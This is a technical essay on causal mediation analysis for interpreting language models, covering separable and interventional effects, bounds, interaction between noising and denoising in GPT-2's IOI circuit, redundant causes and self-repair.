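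Existing data cover only two of the four combinations, because smokers get both components and ex-smokers get neither. Two conditions make it possible to predict the result for nicotine-free cigarettes from these data:

- P(M = m | n = 0, o = 1) = P(M = m | n = 0, o = 0)
- P(Y = y | M = m, n = 0, o = 1) = P(Y = y | M = m, n = 1, o = 1)

Under the first condition, the other components do not affect hypertension. Under the second, once we know a smoker's hypertension status, nicotine gives no further information about heart attacks. If both conditions hold, the mediation formula gives the prediction. A future trial could show this prediction to be wrong, whereas no trial can test cross-world independence. However, this approach requires a treatment whose parts act along separate paths.

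In the coin example, a headache-free version of the drug would leave aspirin intake at M(0), and patients would recover when M(0) matched V. A trial of this version would find a recovery rate of 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on how the coins are related. The rate predicted from the old trials would still be 1/2 in every case, which can be wrong because the second condition fails unless the coins are independent. Considering separable effects therefore does not add information to the old data, but it shows which experiment would answer the question.

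*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* describes a more realistic case. In a hypothetical trial of ivermectin against river blindness, investigators randomly assign the drug and open a clinic that treats its side effects. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to take ivermectin, and there is no clinic. People differ in how inclined they are to accept medical care, which affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who uses the clinic inside it. Neither setting has confounding on its own, and even randomizing both trial membership and the drug would not reveal any. But the inclination links the choice people make outside the trial to the outcome they would have inside it, so cross-world independence fails. Investigators could measure the missing quantity directly by opening a clinic where people still choose for themselves whether to take the drug, provided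 that people make this choice before they hear about the clinic.

The effect can sometimes be identified even when the treatment affects a confounder L. If only nicotine affects L, or only the other components do, data from the two existing groups are enough to identify it, though the formula differs between the two cases. If both affect L, then L is a recanting witness, and identifying the effect requires a trial that separates nicotine from the other components.

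Statisticians disagree about whether mediation analysis needs this kind of story. Didelez (2026), in *Why we Should Rethink Causal Mediation, and What to Do Instead*, prefers separable effects because they correspond to actions, such as removing an ingredient, and doubts that interventional effects correspond to any practical decision. The blog post *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?* gives the counterexample of a single genetic mutation, which has no parts to separate. A scientist can still usefully ask which protein carries the mutation's effect and design a drug to block that route. The post suggests that the scientist imagines intervening on the connection between the mutation and the protein.

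In a network, researchers can intervene on connections. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* represents such interventions by giving every variable that the treatment directly affects its own copy of the treatment. The copies are always equal in ordinary data, but an experiment may set them to different values. The residual stream makes this easy for a transformer. Suppose an early head adds h to the stream on the clean prompt and h' on the corrupted one, and a later head reads the stream x. To patch only the connection between them, a researcher computes the later head's output from

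x − h + h'

and lets every other component read x. This is the basic step of path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the IOI circuit. Interpreting it as a separable effect is an analogy, with the early head's output as the treatment and its copies as the parts. The two ordinary runs correspond to the smokers and the ex-smokers, and the patched runs supply the missing combinations, so nobody has to predict them. The number of combinations grows quickly, however. An output that ten later components read has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

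Researchers can also split the prompt itself. Changing the names and the repetition in the IOI task separately gives four prompts:

| | A name occurs twice | No name occurs twice |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | Mary and John, then John | Mary and John, then Charlie |
| New names | Alice and Bob, then Bob | Alice and Bob, then Charlie |

All four are ordinary sentences, and comparing them isolates the effect of the repetition without overwriting any activation. Attributing that effect to one head, however, requires assuming that the repetition affects the output only through that head. This assumption fails in the IOI circuit, where duplicate-token heads and induction heads both signal the repetition.

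### Reporting a range

An investigator who wants the NIE itself, but cannot justify cross-world independence, can report every value that the data allow. Suppose the mediator and the outcome each take the values 0 and 1. Let pₘ be the probability that M(a') = m, and qₘ the probability that Y(a, m) = 1. The mean of Y(a, M(a')) is the probability that M(a') = 0 and Y(a, 0) = 1, plus the probability that M(a') = 1 and Y(a, 1) = 1. Two events with probabilities p and q occur together with a probability of at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. It follows that

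max(0, p₀ + q₀ − 1) + max(0, p₁ + q₁ − 1) ≤ mean of Y(a, M(a')) ≤ min(p₀, q₀) + min(p₁, q₁)

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* gives the equivalent bounds for the pure direct effect and reports that they are sharp, meaning they cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

In the coin example all four probabilities are 1/2, so the bounds run from 0 to 1 and the NIE could be anything from −1/2 to 1/2. The bounds can be narrower with other data. If 90 percent of untreated patients took aspirin, and treated patients recovered 80 percent of the time with aspirin and 20 percent without it, the bounds would run from 0.7 to 0.9, and the mediation formula would give 0.74.

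These bounds still require no hidden confounding of the mediator and the outcome within a treatment group. In *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) prove for binary variables that if investigators only randomize the treatment and assume nothing about the mediator, the bounds are never narrow enough to determine the sign of the indirect effect. They also reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals and found that 161 tested a causal mechanism quantitatively. Only 16 of these used formal mediation analysis, while about 40 percent used a simpler test of whether the treatment changes the proposed mediator.

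That test can fail in two ways. An average effect of zero on the mediator may conceal opposite effects in different people, and a nonzero effect does not show that the change in the mediator affects anyone's outcome. Blackwell and colleagues show that the first problem disappears if the treatment can move the mediator in only one direction. A zero average then means nobody's mediator changes, which rules out an indirect effect. The second problem remains. The assumption holds in the coin example, because the drug never stops anyone from taking aspirin, but the NIE can still be positive, negative or zero.

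A researcher who observes that an activation differs between clean and corrupted prompts, and concludes that it transmits the difference to the output, relies on the same test. Patching the activation resolves the question, and for a given set of prompt pairs it reduces the bounds to a single number. Bounds are useful to someone who has only summary results. For example, a published study might report how often a feature is active on corrupted prompts, and how often the model succeeds on clean prompts when the feature is forced on or off. These figures are the p's and q's above, so readers can calculate a range for the NIE without the paired runs.

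### Allowing other kinds of confounding

Sequential ignorability requires one set of measured characteristics to deal with all confounding at once. Pearl proposed a more flexible condition in 2014, called piecemeal deconfounding, which Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Representation for Causal Mediation Analysis*, restate with three sets:

- W₁ accounts for confounding between the mediator and the outcome, and the treatment affects nothing in it.
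- W₂, together with W₁, accounts for confounding between the treatment and the mediator.
- W₃, together with W₁, accounts for confounding between the treatment and mediator on one side and the outcome on the other.

Suppose that unemployed people chose for themselves whether to attend the workshops. Earlier depression may affect both work and later mood, so it belongs in W₁. Owning a car may make it easier to attend and to find work (W₂), and having close friends may encourage attendance and improve mood (W₃). The estimand then becomes

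mean of Y(a, M(a')) = Σ over m and w₁ of E[Y(a, m) | w₁] · P(M(a') = m | w₁) · P(w₁)

Investigators can estimate the first factor by adjusting for friends and the second by adjusting for cars, even if no single dataset records both. But they still have to measure every confounder in one of the sets, and the formula requires cross-world independence given W₁. Xu and colleagues try to reduce the need for measurement by training a neural network to infer hidden confounders from related data, such as an applicant's economic status from their address and family background. This works only if the related data contain enough information to recover the confounders.

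A different approach allows unmeasured confounders but restricts what they can do. Faleh, Morelli and Brandt (2026), in *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity*, assume that for any two combinations of treatment and mediator, (t, m) and (t', m'),

E[Y(t, m) − Y(t', m') | A, M, C] = E[Y(t, m) − Y(t', m') | C]

Among people with the same measured characteristics, those who found work may be happier for unmeasured reasons, but on average they must not gain more from having work than the others would. For example, optimism may help people find work and improve their mood, as long as it does not change the effect of having work on their mood.

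Differences between groups can then replace the missing measurements of optimism. Suppose that in one region the workshops raise employment by 10 percentage points and the average score on a mood scale by 2 points, and that in another they raise employment by 30 percentage points and the average score by 3 points. If the direct effect of the workshops and the effect of work are the same in both regions, the additional 20 percentage points of employment account for the additional point of mood. Work therefore raises the score of each person who finds it by 5 points. The indirect effect is 0.5 points in the first region and 1.5 in the second, and the direct effect is 1.5 in both.

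The calculation would fail if the workshops raised employment equally everywhere, because it relies on differences in that effect. It also depends on a correct model of how the treatment and the mediator affect the outcome, which can only partly be checked against the data. And if there is no hidden confounding, the estimates are less precise than those of standard methods. Faleh and colleagues reduce this imprecision by using a neural network to learn how the treatment's effect on the mediator varies. In simulations with at least 2,000 people, the older approach typically had a standard error about 1.5 times as large as theirs.

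In the coin example, the assumption determines the answer in advance. If M(0) and V are equal, the untreated patients who take aspirin are exactly those whom aspirin would help if they also had the drug, and if the coins are opposite, they are exactly those whom it would harm. The assumption excludes both cases, leaving only the one in which the coins are independent.

The same calculation is possible with recorded activations. If a head's output changes more between clean and corrupted prompts in some templates than in others, a researcher can check whether the model's output also changes more in those templates, and estimate the head's effect from the slope relating the two changes. Unlike overwriting the head's output, this method assumes that later layers use the head in the same way in every template.

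### When full access makes these tools unnecessary

A researcher who studies a fixed set of prompt pairs in a deterministic network, and can overwrite the activation, does not need any of these methods to compute the NIE. They become useful when the question changes or when part of the process cannot be rerun:

| Situation | What helps |
|---|---|
| The question concerns typical values of an activation, not the value from one paired prompt | interventional effect, with the pool of prompts stated |
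| The model samples its text at random | interventional effect, averaged over independent samples |
| The question concerns one connection, or one feature of the prompt | separable effect |
| Only summary results are available | bounds |
| Only recorded activations are available | adjustment for measured confounders, or a restriction such as no essential heterogeneity |

The original problem returns when the network converses with people, even if the researcher controls the network completely. Suppose a user replies to a model's first answer, and the mediator is an activation in the model's second answer. The reply affects both this activation and the user's final decision. To compute the NIE, the researcher would need the reply that the same user would have given to a different first answer. The researcher can run the network on both prompts, but the user can respond to only one of the answers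 without knowing the other. The researcher can instead estimate an interventional effect by drawing activations from conversations with other users, or report bounds on the NIE.

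## When a component's effect depends on the rest of the network

Researchers often rank a network's components by a single number, usually each component's natural indirect effect (NIE). This treats the effect as a property of the component, which makes sense only if it stays about the same whatever the rest of the network is doing. Statisticians call this the no-interaction assumption. Under it, the NIE, measured with the rest of the network in its clean state, equals the pure indirect effect (PIE), measured with the rest in its corrupted state. The assumption can fail even when researchers have full access to the network, but that access makes it easy to check.

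Vig and colleagues needed the assumption in 2020 to explain a surprising result. The total effect of changing a gendered word was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, as it would be in a linear model. They proved that the sum is exact if, for every sentence,

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

The left side is the NIE and the right side is the PIE. To see whether the two agree, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and patched the attention weights of one head at a time. The output was the probability of a continuation suited to the farmer ("was screaming") divided by the probability of one suited to the nurse ("was caring"). Across all heads and sentences, a linear fit between the two sides had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78.

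This is reasonable evidence that interactions were small on average in that experiment. It is weaker evidence about any particular head, because the line leaves 22 percent of the variance unexplained and only a few heads had large effects.

### Four runs of the network

Checking the assumption for one component and one pair of prompts takes four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run, and one patched run in each direction. The interaction effect (INT) uses all four:

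INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

If we add the PIE, two pairs of terms cancel:

PIE + INT = [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] + [Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')]
= Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))
= NIE

The total effect is the NIE plus the pure direct effect (PDE), so it follows that

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

INT is the change in the component's effect when its bypass, meaning everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component, goes from corrupted to clean. We can also group the four terms differently:

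INT = [Y(a) − Y(a', M(a))] − [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')]

The change in the component's effect when the bypass goes from corrupted to clean equals the change in the bypass's effect when the component goes from corrupted to clean. The four runs therefore cannot determine whether this interaction belongs to the component or to the bypass. Noising includes all of it in the component's measured effect, while denoising includes none of it.

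Epidemiologists call the same contrast "mediated interaction". *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the four-term formula and describes a scheme by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele that also splits the PDE into two parts. One part is the direct effect with the mediator fixed at a reference value, and the other is the interaction that arises because the untreated mediator differs from that value. In a network, the reference could be an activation of zero. The choice of reference changes how the PDE splits but does not affect INT.

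### OR and AND

Suppose that the component and the bypass each carry a 1 on the clean prompt and a 0 on the corrupted prompt. The later layers combine the two values by a logical rule:

| Rule | Y(a') | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a) | PIE | NIE | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (at least one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND (both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
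| XOR (exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

If the output is the OR of the component and the bypass, corrupting the component (noising) changes nothing because the bypass still supplies a 1, so a component that can produce the whole output looks useless. If the output is their AND, restoring the component (denoising) changes nothing because the bypass is still 0, so denoising fails to detect the component. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend noising for AND structures and denoising for OR structures, but a researcher seldom knows in advance which kind a circuit contains.

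An invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates an AND between components. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring "Nobel" alone leaves a random word where "Peace" should be.

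*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) contrasts two similar cases from medicine. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. The effect is an interaction because the damage is harmful only while its cause persists. Strong radiation damages the gonads permanently, so infertility can follow even after the exposure has ended, and the effect is purely indirect.

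Differences in terminology can hide this dependence. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes an example by Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither works alone, so the direct effect and the indirect effect (meaning the PIE) are both zero, even though the drug cures people. As the 2026 patching papers use the term, the protein's NIE equals the total effect.

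In the XOR row, the component helps against a corrupted background and does harm against a clean one, so an average over both backgrounds would describe neither effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a similar reversal in a study of *Helicobacter pylori* infection, where alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones.

### How the size of the interaction depends on the prompts

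Real activations are vectors, and later layers rarely apply a clean logical rule. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive what determines INT in the general case. Let z' be the residual stream just after the component has written to it in the corrupted run. Let δ_M = M(a) − M(a') be the component's shift between the two prompts, δ_B the bypass's shift, and Ψ(z) the output that the later layers compute from a stream z. Each of the four runs evaluates Ψ at one corner of a parallelogram:

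- Y(a') = Ψ(z')
- Y(a', M(a)) = Ψ(z' + δ_M)
- Y(a, M(a')) = Ψ(z' + δ_B)
- Y(a) = Ψ(z' + δ_M + δ_B)

The PIE is the change in Ψ along one edge of the parallelogram, and the NIE is the change along the opposite edge. If the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M is the same along both edges, the two effects are equal. They can differ only if the slope changes as we move across from one edge to the other, and the second derivative measures how fast it changes. Adding up these changes over the whole parallelogram gives an exact formula:

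INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. In one dimension, for example, if Ψ(z) = z², z' = 0, δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 3, the four runs give INT = 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

The formula implies an upper limit:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖

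where the maximum is over the points z of the parallelogram. It requires Ψ to be smooth, which holds for the softmax, normalization and GELU operations in GPT-2.

There is no interaction if either shift is zero, because then two pairs of corners coincide. There is also none if Ψ is additive on the parallelogram, meaning it is a function of the component's movement plus a function of the bypass's movement. An additive Ψ can still be nonlinear. For example, if the component moves only z₁ and the bypass moves only z₂, then INT is zero for Ψ(z₁, z₂) = z₁² + z₂. Normalization tends to break additivity because it divides the entire stream by a measure of the stream's size, so each component affects the scale of every other component's contribution.

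The formula explains why similar prompts tend to produce small interactions. A corrupted prompt that halves both shifts reduces INT to about a quarter, but the NIE and the PIE only to about half. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the dependence on δ_M by gradually moving the activations of six heads in the IOI circuit from one value to the other. INT changed in proportion to the distance, with a negative slope for the name mover 9.9 and a positive one for the S-inhibition head 8.6. The upper limit is of little practical use for measurement, since finding the maximum curvature of a real model is much harder than making the fourth run.

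Ψ also includes the output measure, so a different measure can change the interaction or even its sign. Suppose that the component and the bypass each add 2 to the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, starting from 0. If we consider only these two names, the same four runs give three different answers:

| Output measure | Y(a') | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a) | PIE | NIE | INT |
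|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of the right name | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.28 |
| Ratio of the probabilities | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 6.4 | 47.2 | 40.8 |

A claim that two parts of a network interact is therefore incomplete without the measure used. In 2020, Vig and colleagues used a ratio, which exaggerates interactions when effects are large, but in GPT-2 small the pronoun change raised the ratio by only about 25 percent on average. If a network simply adds logits, two parts that each raise the ratio by 10 percent have an interaction of just 1 percent of the starting value. On their sentences about professions, the average increase was more than a hundredfold, so even such a network could show a large interaction.

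### How often the two rankings disagree

If INT were negligible, noising and denoising would rank components in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several small language models by mean NIE and by mean PIE. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Change that produces the corrupted prompt | Correlation of NIE and PIE ranks |
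|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word from singular to plural | 0.989 |
| IOI | the names change places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one profession or gendered word | 0.826 |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17") | the last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are. The two IOI rows support this best, since the task stays the same and only the corruption changes. The greater-than task fits less well, because its prompts differ in just two digits. The distance in the formula is between activations, though, and a small edit to the text can move activations a long way if it changes what the network has to compute.

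The correlations also cover every head, including the many with almost no effect, whose order is partly arbitrary. These heads alone could in principle produce a low correlation. Whether the disagreement matters depends on which heads change rank, and researchers can judge this in the IOI circuit because they already have a description of what its heads do.

### Compiled programs

Some benchmarks avoid the need for such a description by using networks that people have written. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the right explanation is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT is very small in these compiled models. They attribute this to the models being piecewise affine, meaning that within each region of activations the output is a constant plus a weighted sum. If all four runs fall in the same region, INT is exactly zero.

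In such models, noising and denoising give every component nearly the same score. A benchmark built on them cannot show whether a localization method would overlook one side of an OR or of an AND, and it is an easier test than a trained language model would be. Compiled models are still useful for identifying methods that fail even without interactions. But a benchmark should report INT for each program, and would be more informative if it gave extra weight to any programs with sizeable interactions.

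### What single heads do in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of all 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows ten of these heads. Effects are in logits, and ranks run from the most positive effect to the most negative across all 144 heads.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
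|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
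| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.849 (143) | −0.828 (143) | 0.021 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 comes close to the OR case. Patching its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing that output from a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because other heads then do most of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the effects of the primary and backup name movers are far from additive, while those of a random set of heads of the same size are roughly additive.

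Head 9.6 is a more serious problem for anyone who ranks heads by NIE. Noising it slightly improves the model's answers, so this name mover is among the three lowest-ranked heads, next to the heads that lower the right name's logit. Wang and colleagues, however, found a large drop when they replaced its output. The two results are compatible because their path patching measured only the head's direct influence on the logits, whereas ordinary noising also captures how the change affects later heads.

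The duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads resemble the AND case. Most of them have a PIE within 0.02 of zero, and their NIE is almost entirely INT. This is partly because the corrupted prompt contains the names Alice, Bob and Charlie. Denoising one of these heads restores the signal that a name has occurred twice, but the name movers still have no "Mary" to copy and no "John" to avoid. The S-inhibition heads depend on the same names, and their PIE ranges only from −0.02 to 0.25.

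A corrupted prompt that keeps the two names but removes the repetition, such as "When Mary and John went out, Charlie gave a drink to", would probably give these heads a larger PIE. This prediction is based on the circuit's description and would take little compute to test. If it is right, the PIE of zero is due more to this pair of prompts than to the heads.

The two negative name movers lower the logit difference against either background, though 10.7 lowers it less in a clean run. A list of the heads with the most positive effects leaves both out. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects would include both, and 10.7 has the largest absolute NIE in the circuit.

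INT alone does not identify a head's role. It is positive both for the induction heads, which are useful only in combination with other heads, and for head 10.7, whose harm the rest of the network partly offsets. Only five of the eight backup name movers have the negative INT expected of a backup. Averages can also mislead, because for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs is larger than its mean.

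### Changing one upstream head

A large INT does not imply that a head interacts strongly with each of its neighbours. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* tests a narrower question, which is whether a name mover's measured effect still holds after a single S-inhibition head has changed. Let u be a replacement output for the S-inhibition head, v a replacement output for the name mover, and 0 the clean output of either. The test computes

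T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

This has the same form as INT, with one S-inhibition head in place of the whole bypass. Patching one head at a time cannot measure it, because when a researcher patches only the S-inhibition head, the name mover recomputes its output. The experiment adds the missing runs, in which the S-inhibition head has changed and the name mover's output is held at a chosen value.

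In GPT-2 small, T was small. Across 31 combinations of prompt and head pair, its typical size had a median of 0.007 logits, or 2.62 percent of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest single value in a run was typically 17.4 percent of that effect. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small T in all eight sentence templates. The replication's planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to rounding error.

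The result is compatible with the INT of −2.281 for head 9.9. One S-inhibition head makes up a small part of the bypass, so δ_B is much smaller, and head 9.9's large interaction may be with other components. The experiment also fixes the name mover's output, which excludes the main way S-inhibition heads are thought to work, by changing what the name movers attend to and therefore write. It supports the claim that the later layers nearly add the two outputs once both are given.

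It also gives a reason not to estimate interactions without the additional runs. A cubic model fitted to ordinary single-head patches mispredicted T by a median of 7.45 logits, whereas assuming T was zero gave an error of 0.010.

### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Denoising gives a measure without INT, but it can miss parts of a circuit. In the IOI circuit, only one of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads is among the 26 heads with the highest PIE. Choosing more similar prompts also shrinks INT, but it can miss the same kinds of heads. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the heads that detect the repetition drop out of both rankings, which partly explains why the rankings agree better. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, only a search through combinations of components is guaranteed to control for interactions, and that is infeasible for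 large models.

They recommend reporting INT instead, following Ikram and VanderWeele, who argue that mediated interaction often corresponds to a real biological process and should not be treated as a statistical nuisance. This requires modest compute. Noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per prompt pair, including the clean and corrupted runs, and adding denoising brings the total to 290.

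In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort connections by comparing a circuit found by noising with one found by denoising. They classify connections that appear only in the noising circuit as parts of an AND, those that appear only in the denoising circuit as parts of an OR, and those that appear in both as additive. In their experiments, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function, and ANDs joined paths with different, necessary functions.

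The sorting depends on the threshold each search uses to decide which components matter. Chen and colleagues warn that additive connections will be misclassified if the two searches are not equally strict. A yes-or-no criterion can also hide large interactions. Head 9.9 is among the top 26 by both measures, so the same rule applied to heads would class it as additive, although INT cancels nearly nine tenths of its PIE. Reporting the values of both measures would show this interaction.

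Using both rankings also works better than using either one, at least for IOI. By a count from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, the top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the circuit's 26, the top 26 by PIE include 14, and the two lists together include 23. The remaining three are the two negative name movers and one backup name mover that favors the wrong name. They have the three lowest PIEs of all 144 heads, so a researcher who also examined large negative effects would find them. This is encouraging, but it makes the method look better than it is, because the cut-off of 26 comes from already knowing the circuit's size, and the combined lists also contain at least 12 heads from outside the circuit.

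The case study has two other advantages that most research lacks. First, Wang and colleagues had already disabled heads in groups and worked out what each group does. Their results make it possible to tell that a negative INT reflects backup copying in one head and that a positive INT reflects dependence on context in another. Second, the circuit is unusually modular. Where a function is spread over many components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues expect INT to mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. Even in this circuit, INT compares one head with everything else at once, so it can show that head 9.9 matters less when the rest of the network is clean, but not which of the other heads is responsible.

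## When several components can do the same job

To find out which heads are responsible for an interaction, a researcher has to patch several at once. Most studies instead test components one at a time and treat those with large effects as the mechanism. This assumes that every cause has a detectable effect when tested alone, and that the effects of single components add up to the effect of the group. Both assumptions can fail when one component can replace another.

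In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces these assumptions to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973. In this theory, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. Noising applies this test to a component by removing its clean value and checking whether the behavior persists.

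### Redundant causes

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either one of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken. So a test that counts a throw as a cause only if the bottle would not have broken without it implies that neither throw broke the bottle. Philosophers call this case overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown.

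A toy network shows how overdetermination and preemption differ. A primary component and a backup each write 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them writes 1. On the corrupted prompt, both write 0. Under overdetermination, both write 1 on the clean prompt. Under preemption, the primary writes 1 on the clean prompt, which keeps the backup at 0. If the primary stops writing 1 on that prompt, the backup writes 1 instead.

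| Experiment | Effect under overdetermination | Effect under preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise the primary | 0 | 0 |
| Noise the backup | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise the primary | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise the backup | 1 | 0 |
| Noise both | 1 | 1 |
| Noise the primary while holding the backup at its clean value | 0 | 1 |
| Noise the backup after noising the primary | 1 | 1 |

Overdetermination is the OR case again. Denoising detects the components but noising one component at a time misses them, so Mueller recommends testing in both directions. Under preemption, testing in both directions is not enough, because the dormant backup has the same value on both prompts and denoising misses it too.

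Mueller writes that under preemption, ablating one component at a time (removing its contribution) would still reveal the primary component. This is true only if the backup compensates partially. In the table, the backup compensates fully, so even the primary component seems to have no effect.

In 2024, preemption was already known in language models, but according to Mueller, nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. When components have similar effects, those effects often add, so each component remains detectable. But a milder form of overdetermination could occur if either of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum, because removing one of them would then change little.

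Accepting a few missed causes to keep the search manageable may bias the resulting picture of the network. Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missed components would not be a random sample.

### Chains of dependence

Single tests can also mislead when components act in sequence. In another standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder. But survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. In a network, patching component A may change component B, and patching B may change the output, even though patching A leaves the output unchanged.

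Mueller, citing the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, notes that dependence does carry over from A to the output if A can produce every value of B and every path from A to the output passes through B. Individual heads and neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many other components also influence B and the residual stream provides paths around it. All paths from earlier components do pass through the whole residual stream after a layer, but it contains too much information to interpret easily.

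A search that keeps only components with a large effect on the final output can therefore miss the early steps of a computation. Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. An earlier study found a circuit of features for this behavior. Features are directions in activation space that a second trained model extracts. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promoted the next item of a sequence, but nothing that fed into that feature.

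Mueller repeated the search using this feature's activation, instead of the model's prediction, as the output measure. The new circuit begins with layer 0 features that respond to particular numbers. These feed into layer 1 features that respond to sequences of numbers in any order, which feed into layer 2 features that respond to increasing sequences. A parallel chain runs from features for all commas to features for commas in lists of numbers. These inputs suggest that the layer 3 feature mainly handles numbers, not ordered lists in general.

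This is a single case with hand-written labels, but it shows that the omission happens in practice. But including every local dependence also brought features for numbered citations into the new circuit, and these may reflect the sample of text more than how the model counts. Mueller suggests using more varied data to filter out such features, and reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about the two components it connects, not about the output.

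### Self-repair in language models

The backup name movers of the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues reported in 2022, are an early example of preemption. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how well they compensate when the three name movers are removed. The logit difference falls only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57.

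In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Researchers now usually call it self-repair. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed it partly to the final normalization and partly to a few neurons, and concluded that it was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. The experiment moved these neurons gradually from their clean value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to their value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured the contribution of units further downstream. For most of these units it was close to a straight line:

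contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the moved neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the signal in normal operation and opposes it less as the signal weakens. In this account, the unit stops opposing the signal once an ablation removes it, and nothing switches on. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

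The straight lines are good evidence against a backup that switches on only past a threshold, at least on this task. But Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, and they measured a single answer token. If the account holds more widely, many backups would be easier to detect than the dormant one in the table, because they would have an effect in the clean run. That effect could be harmful, in which case a list of the most helpful components would omit them.

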